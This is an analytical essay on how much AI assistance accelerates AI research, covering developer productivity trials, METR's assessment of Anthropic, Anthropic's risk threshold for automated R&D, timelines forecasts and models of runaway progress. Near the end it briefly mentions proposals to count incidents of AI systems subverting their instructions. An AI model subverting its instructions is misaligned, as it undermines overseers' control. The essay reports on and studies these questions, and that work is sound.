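METR started a second experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (about 1.2 times as fast) and the new ones took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). Both results are consistent with no effect, and the interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

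METR thinks both figures are too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown a large speed-up.

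This could have a considerable effect. Suppose AI makes the submitted work 1.2 times as fast, but a developer holds back a quarter of their work (measured by how long it would take by hand) and AI makes that part three times as fast. Then the true speed-up is 1 / (0.75/1.2 + 0.25/3), or about 1.4.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer a reliable way to measure the speedup.

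### Much more code, a little more software

Larger studies from 2026 avoid the problem of unwilling volunteers by using records of ordinary work. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's engineers between January and April, as the company introduced Anthropic's Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. Both are agents that edit files and run programs on their own after a programmer types an instruction. To estimate what the early adopters would have done without the tools, the researchers used the records of engineers who never used either one.

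On that comparison, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging it adds them to the product. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI assistants, so the 24% comes on top of any gain from those. Engineers chose whether to adopt, which could bias the result, but the same calculation with a made-up adoption date in October 2025 found no effect. The researchers work for Microsoft and acknowledge that this may have influenced them. Their results favour Microsoft's product. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without AI, compared with 11% more for Claude Code.

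A pull request is still not finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used internal records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare early adopters with late ones. The table gives output with AI as a multiple of output without it.

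| Measure | Demirer and colleagues: individuals, all AI tools | Chen and Stratton: whole companies, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 1.30 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Not given |
| Finished output | 1.3 (releases) | No more than 1.12 (completed work items) |

The columns differ widely in the top rows, partly because Demirer and colleagues studied people who had adopted every generation of tool, while Chen and Stratton averaged over all the engineers at a company that had bought one. The columns nearly agree in the bottom rows. A seventeenfold increase in code accompanied a 30% increase in releases.

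Chen and Stratton trace much of the loss to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in how much people used new apps. They can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or customers just haven't found them yet.

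Scientific research is somewhat closer than shipping an app to finding a better way to train a model. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they didn't submit or post more papers.

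Six months is a short time to finish a paper. The free access also changed habits only modestly, raising the share who used AI to clean data from 25% to 34% and the share who used it for analysis from 35% to 42%. Comparing everyone who got the tool with everyone who didn't therefore gives fairly weak evidence about people who work with agents all day, as the staff of leading AI developers do.

### What staff at AI companies report

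Their own reports are much higher. In April 2026, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic did not publish the question, so it isn't clear whether people were estimating how much faster they did particular tasks or how much more valuable their whole month's work was.

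In a May 2026 review, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff who used the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied partly on the survey to argue that the model posed very little risk from automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

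Early claims about what AI contributed may also be overstated. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had given it.

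METR's survey of technical workers also found evidence that some people overstate their gains from AI. Seven people gave answers of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know the results of its 2025 trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

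Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in April that the true labour uplift at AI companies was about 1.55 for all research work and 1.75 for the engineering part, but said he had little confidence in either figure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that his later private estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding alone is 2. These estimates are more relevant than the speed of a single task because they address labour uplift, but they are judgements by well-informed outsiders rather than measurements.

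Lifland and colleagues make a good argument for still taking the staff surveys seriously. If people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, the trend is informative. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported multiplier rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled roughly every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for the unusually large step to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's surveys for its two previous Opus models had fewer than 20 respondents each, so that trend is shaky. METR's larger group estimated in retrospect that its multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, which means the gain above 1 doubled about every seven months.

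Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's company-level assessment of Anthropic also drew on such surveys. Their quality therefore matters for company-level estimates as well as individual ones.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it four times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before. The whole project becomes

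1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) ≈ 1.43

times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. And if AI brings new work with it, the gain shrinks. In a 40-hour week, the faster coding saves 12 hours. Four extra hours of checking the AI's code would reduce the overall speed-up from 1.43 to 1.25.

People who change how they work in response to AI may gain slightly more than the 40% example suggests. If code takes little effort to produce, a researcher can write more of it and perhaps save effort elsewhere, for example by running a quick test instead of thinking hard about whether an idea is sound. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well additional AI output can substitute for human effort at the next stage of producing software. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean no substitution at all. Applying this value to the 40% example,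 which stretches it beyond the setting they studied, raises the gain from 1.43 to only about 1.49.

The same arithmetic may explain why sensible people estimate a fourfold speedup when the actual figure is much lower. Suppose a researcher with AI spends a third of her week on jobs that it makes ten times as fast. Without AI, this week's work would have taken her 2/3 + 10/3 = 4 weeks, so she could honestly report a fourfold speedup on that work. But she would never have done all of it without AI. If those jobs also took a third of her week before she had AI, her old workload now takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 weeks, which makes her 1.43 times as fast.

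Her gain is between 1.43 and 4, depending on how much the extra work is worth. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, which would move their answers towards the top of that range. The small increase in finished software suggests the real gain is closer to the bottom, at least for models from early 2026. Later models can do more of the job, including some of the checking, so today's gains are probably larger.

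### Who gains most

In most of this research, beginners gain more than experts. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study of customer-support staff whose productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices. In the three company trials of early coding assistants, Cui and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced developers, and Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active ones. The slowdown METR found is consistent with this pattern, since its developers were experts on their own code.

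The pattern varies, however. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers got a larger boost than mid-level engineers, who merged about 21% more when they used the tools three days a week. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studied the open-source projects of American public companies after the launch of GitHub Copilot. Coding productivity rose among senior developers, while juniors turned to creating more valuable projects.

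Beginners who gain speed from AI may also learn less from their work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which those who had AI help understood their work less well afterwards, unless they had used it to explain things instead of handing the work over.

AI helps weaker workers most, but that doesn't mean it helps followers catch up. A follower is short of chips, money or secrets, and its researchers may be as experienced as the leader's. None of these studies covers a follower's staff, so the evidence on whether followers gain as much from the same public tools is indirect.

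Some evidence suggests that AI coding tools spread easily. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,097 developers worldwide. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries is shrinking.

Skill with AI tools may spread more slowly than access to them. In Borg's experiment, the people most skilled with AI saved about twice as much time as the typical participant. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer tried Copilot CLI were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether coworkers persuaded each other or whether similar people work together. If coworkers do pick up habits from each other, a company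 whose staff started early has an advantage that a rival can't get by buying a subscription, though probably a temporary one.

The leader may also have a better model than the public can buy, which would give it a small advantage while people do most of the work without AI and a considerably larger one once AI helps with most of it. Suppose the leader's private model makes coding four times as fast, and the public model that the follower uses makes it three times as fast. If coding is 40% of the work and the rest is done without AI, the leader's projects go 1.43 times as fast as they would without AI and the follower's go 1.36 times as fast, so the leader is only 5% faster. If AI instead speeds up 90% of the work by the same factors, the figures are 3.1 and 2.5, and the leader is 23% faster.

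### An experiment that would settle the size

METR lists several ways to fix its trial, all with drawbacks. Short, intensive, well-paid experiments would lose fewer participants, but the work would be less typical. Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks that suit AI, but would make the trial less realistic. Having each developer use AI for either every task or none would also prevent this, but more AI enthusiasts might refuse to take part than already do, and the results would be noisier.

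In METR's survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because its salary figures were rough estimates, the answers varied enormously, and most of the benefit of a productive employee goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers as well, and then actually removing AI access for a month from some of the people asked.

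The most useful experiment would take place inside a leading AI company and would randomize whole teams rather than individuals, since one person's faster coding can create more reviewing for a colleague. For a month or two, some teams would work without AI, some with the best public model and some with the company's private one. Each team would write down its research questions beforehand, and judges who didn't know which tools the team had would score the results. Comparing the teams without AI to those with the public model would measure the labour uplift, and comparing the public model to the private one would measure the part of the uplift available only to the leader.

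That second comparison would be difficult because the difference in the 40% example is only 5%, while METR's interval for its 47 new developers ran from 15% less time to 9% more. A similar experiment would need about fifteen times as much data to have a good chance of detecting a 5% difference. The total effect of AI should be much easier to detect if it is anywhere near the 1.7 that Greenblatt estimates.

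Taking AI away from 100 researchers for a month would not be very expensive. If AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive, losing it cuts their output by about 41%. At the $350,000 a year that junior research scientists earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, the month would waste about $1.2 million in salaries, which is trivial next to what either company spends on computing power. A company in a race would be more concerned about the delay to whatever those researchers were building.

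## How much AI speeds up a whole company's progress

An evaluator can measure how fast a company's models improve instead of timing its researchers. This measure accounts for any programming speedup that doesn't lead to better models. But it also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period, such as hiring and new training methods, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from these.

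### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is probably the most thorough attempt so far to measure this speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz notes that they also saw Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

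METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A year of work would bring less than 16 months of progress at the old pace if the figure is 1.3, a speedup outsiders might not notice, and three years of progress if it is 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks tracks progress in messier work.

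### A steeper line on one company's index

The main public evidence is a chart of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a copy of the chart. The newer trend on that copy is about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

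The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about METR's method. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of these unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

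When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the drop, both about whether the scores are accurate. The drop therefore may not mean that AI speeds up Anthropic more than the industry as a whole, or that Anthropic is pulling away.

One possibility is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be progress that Anthropic had already made, and the true figure would be closer to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A developer can raise its scores by training on the kinds of questions used in tests, without making the model much more useful. If rivals do more of this, comparing Anthropic's models with theirs is misleading, and 1.9 may be about right. Anthropic's models would then also compare better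 in real work than they do on a shared index.

So the 1.4 is a reason to doubt the size of Anthropic's acceleration, but it is little evidence of how fast other companies are moving. Estimating their speed would require a separate trend for each company, on a scale that measures them all the same way.

### How much of the acceleration AI causes

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Cotra takes the assessment to mean that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later, whatever set it off.

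METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause. The rest of its reasoning is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was withholding confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

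The full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain too. The published quotations support different answers. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another gave a favourite explanation, but readers can see only that it is a "non-AI factor". METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

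None of this contradicts the 80% figure, because AI can speed people up a great deal without doing the most important work alone. But the 80% figure rests on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot check, whereas the 1.9 figure at least comes with a published chart.

### The dispute over a factor of two

On the same day, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report Anthropic had issued in August. Anthropic's safety policy contains a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automation rather than from more chips or other inputs.

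In the public version of its August report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

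METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold by now. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. Half a year later, METR thinks it has found roughly that kind of acceleration. The difference between a true July figure of 1.97 and one of 2.03 matters for Anthropic's obligations under its own policy, but it hardly matters for the race between AI developers, given the wide uncertainty.

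### Why 1.7 times the progress is more than 1.7 times the labour

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's two estimates to calculate that AI alone is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) The group notes that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

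The same number, 1.7, appeared earlier as Greenblatt's estimate of labour uplift at AI companies, and the two are easy to confuse. On Redwood Research's formula, a labour uplift of X makes overall progress 2/3 × X^0.55 + 1/3 times as fast. An uplift of 1.7 therefore speeds up progress only about 1.2 times. To get progress that is 1.7 times as fast, one has to solve the formula the other way:

X = [(1.7 − 1/3) × 3/2]^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.7.

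The result ranges from about 2.8 to 11 with the other exponents that Redwood Research considers plausible. If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than most outside estimates suggested.

Anthropic's own figures give some support for this. The company said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to that figure. Every model gave a labour uplift above 2, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a strong assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree. An uplift of 2 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Cotra, who thinks a full doubling of the pace would require an uplift of roughly 10, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 with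 internal models. These reports have the usual weaknesses of staff surveys, but if 12 is right, Redwood's formula implies progress about 3 times as fast, at the very top of METR's range.

The 1.7 figure surprised Lifland and colleagues, who calculated it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and lose all its people than employ the best people in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows the predicted arrival of the superhuman researcher under each of their methods.

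| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

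The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because they rely heavily on what METR or Anthropic has reported about a single company. If the 1.7 figure is wrong, several of the dates shift together. The last date moves later when the full model must also match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May, because growth since May then looks less steep.

A forecaster who gave an outcome less than a 4% chance and then reads that it happened should raise that estimate a lot, but should also question the measurement. At the low end of METR's range, the total acceleration is 1.3 and AI's part is about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

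### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra sees a doubled pace mainly as a sign of further acceleration. As models improve, they should speed up researchers more, helping them build better models sooner. She says that if the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

A simple calculation with invented assumptions shows why such extrapolations are so abrupt. Suppose the pace of progress has already doubled, and doubles again each time developers make as much progress as used to take two years. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the pace instead stays at double the old one, those two years bring four years' worth of progress, which is a lot but not enough to imply superintelligence.

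We can't tell from the chart which of these futures to expect, because they differ in the returns to research and a single year of faster progress fits both. For this reason, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of whether research will soon be fully automated from whether progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He updated strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second. He also argues that sceptics who accept the faster progress but doubt that AI labour caused it need another explanation, most likely that research effort now produces more progress than it used to.

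### One speed-up that arrived twice

Reasoning models could also explain faster progress. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. OpenAI introduced the first ones in late 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, but coding agents were too weak then to have caused it.

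After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist split that trend up by company in a LessWrong comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models pulled ahead, so for a while its trend was also the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration in 2024, but they show one of about a factor of two in late 2025, with a roughly straight line before and after. nostalgebraist suggests that this is the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. If AI assistance had produced a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the industry to be moving four times as fast as it originally was, but it isn't moving that fast.

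This is a serious objection, and it fits METR's view that something besides AI helped the pace pick up in late 2025. It also fits METR's statement that training compute was not growing faster, since a company can change how it trains without buying chips faster. It doesn't refute the 80%, because METR says it has reasons that Anthropic redacted. But readers can't reliably tell from the public chart alone whether Anthropic's AI doubled its pace or Anthropic adopted a better training method late.

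Growth in an industry total can speed up simply because a faster-growing company makes up more of it. Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total kept rising.

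dprkay's objection concerns the shape of the line. He redrew the chart several ways (with the help of a Claude model) and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, also matched the points quite well. His own guess is that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. He also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, because the error bars are very large. A jump would matter less for the race than a steeper slope, since it widens a lead once, while a steeper slope goes on widening it for as long as the rival's stays flatter.

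If late adoption of reinforcement learning caused the break, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope. If AI assistance caused it, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, and OpenAI's line should now show a second break, since its speed-up from reinforcement learning came long ago.

### What other developers' figures show

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. One team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because researchers now took those problems to agents.

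These figures measure activity, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast. Available computing power had also grown, which would raise the number of experiments even without agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny share of agents' output. A day of agent work measures running time, so it may be worth much less than a researcher's day, or occasionally more.

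Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's public models gained roughly 11 ECI points a year, slightly slower than the industry's 14, so there was no second acceleration by spring 2026. This is a weak test, however, because OpenAI's agents only began working more hours than its employees in summer 2026.

Spending on agents is very unequal even within OpenAI. By mid-August, the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 of computing a day at customer prices, against about $600 for the median. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, thinks a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most are still hesitant. If so, the company could gain a lot more from models it already has. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, concludes that early access to a model and a large budget for running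 it could reinforce each other as competitive advantages. At $7,000 a day and 250 working days a year, one heavy user costs $1.75 million at customer prices, five times a junior scientist's salary. OpenAI's real cost is lower because it runs its own models, an advantage that a follower renting them doesn't have.

METR measured only one company, and no comparable assessment of Google DeepMind or a Chinese developer seems to exist. This leaves the evidence seriously incomplete, because the question is about a difference between companies.

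The time horizons of public models give a rough measure of the industry's progress. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. Going from 1 to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months averages one every 4.2 months.

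If the two figures are comparable, the recent pace is about 17% above that average, but the comparison is loose because the 27-hour figure is based on newer, harder tasks. A steady doubling time corresponds roughly to a straight line on an index like ECI, and a 17% steeper line would be a much smaller change than Anthropic's. The change may be smaller partly because public models appear later than internal ones. The trend also tracks only the best model at the time, so it can't show whether companies trailing the leader are speeding up too.

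### A private speed-up and a shared one

Three hypothetical cases show how much the missing comparison matters. Suppose a leader and a rival start at the same level, and the leader's models then improve 1.9 times as fast as before. The rival might get none of this speed-up, half of it, or all of it. These cases assume that each company's pace depends on the AI help it gets at the time, not on how good its models already are.

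| What the rival gets | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| Half of it, from the start | 2.8 months | 5.7 months |
| All of it, six months late | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
| All of it, from the start | None | None |

After one year, the second and third rivals are exactly level with each other, although one is still falling steadily behind and the other no longer is. METR's data cover about one year of faster progress, so even an identical assessment of a second company might not have shown which kind of rival it was.

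If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic look most like the third case, with OpenAI as the early company. Each got roughly the same speed-up, about a year apart, and the advantage moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic caught up, according to nostalgebraist, because its line was slightly steeper than OpenAI's before either break and still is. In that case, a large acceleration at one company does not indicate a lasting lead. If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration, the outcome depends on whether, and how soon, rivals have models as good for research as Anthropic's internal ones.

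### What companies could measure

Researchers at GovAI, a centre that studies how to govern AI, have proposed measurements that companies and outside groups could track with government support. Two of them are directly relevant to the race between AI developers.

One measure of automation is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to computing power instead of people. This share should rise as AI takes over work. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents cost $600 a day in August, while a junior scientist's salary of $350,000 comes to $1,400 per working day. Counting only those two items, capital's share was about 30%. If followers showed a much lower share with similar models, they would be automating more slowly. However, buying more chips for experiments also raises a company's capital share, even if AI has not taken over any more work.

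The other measure is how researchers divide their time. When agents take over coding, people should spend more of the day on the remaining work, such as choosing experiments, or on waiting for chips to become free. Tracking this would show what now limits a company's progress, and whether the limit is the same for leader and follower. OpenAI's second report on research acceleration, in November, included both the cost of agents relative to labour and how researchers spend their time. GovAI's researchers also want companies to count incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions. These counts matter more for oversight, but a company that has to halt research after such an incident also loses time, as OpenAI did when it paused some training this summer.

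Neither measure directly shows how fast a company is progressing. To find out whether AI is widening a lead, evaluators would have to collect both measures at a leader and a follower over the same period of about two years. They would also have to score both companies' internal models on the same index and record each model's date. If the company that automated more also gained more points for the same growth in chips, AI assistance would be the likely reason. The estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw at Anthropic would make this comparison much easier, but Anthropic redacted them to keep them from the companies that the comparison would have to include.

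## Whether faster research feeds on itself or meets limits

Each improvement gives a company better or cheaper automated researchers, but it also uses up an idea that was easier to find than the next one will be. Whether the pace of progress keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger, and a single year of faster progress, like the one METR measured at Anthropic, isn't enough to tell.

### A test for compounding

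Forethought illustrates the two effects with a toy model in which AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into the first eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

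The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling efficiency once therefore multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the number of researchers has doubled, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. That is 0.71 times at r = 2 and 1.35 times at r = 0.7. At r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, so this is the dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one.

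Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Forethought thinks this gain is perhaps similar to what leading AI systems now gain in a year from software, hardware and spending combined. An observer in the first few months might easily mistake the slowing progress for a runaway process.

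### How large r is

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Forethought's 2025 report relied mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for several fields. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and found a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
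|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficient use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is Forethought's own. The typical algorithm for large datasets improved by 28% a year over several decades, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Forethought recommends taking the figure with "an especially large grain of salt."

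The report then makes two adjustments. Most of these estimates leave out gains from refining a model after its main training, and all of them leave out abilities that earlier software didn't have. Correcting each omission might double r, so Forethought's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power grew every year in the period the data cover, and the test assumes fixed hardware, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are judgements, and either one is large enough to move r across 1.

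*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Given this uncertainty, we can conclude little more from r than that runaway progress is possible.

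### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The test also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better technology helps: it makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI researchers alone soon stop speeding up research if it has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks.

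In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the feedback must be under these conditions to produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They put r at about 1, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Research productivity therefore has to double over those 4.5 points, or rise about 15% per point, just to keep the pace steady.

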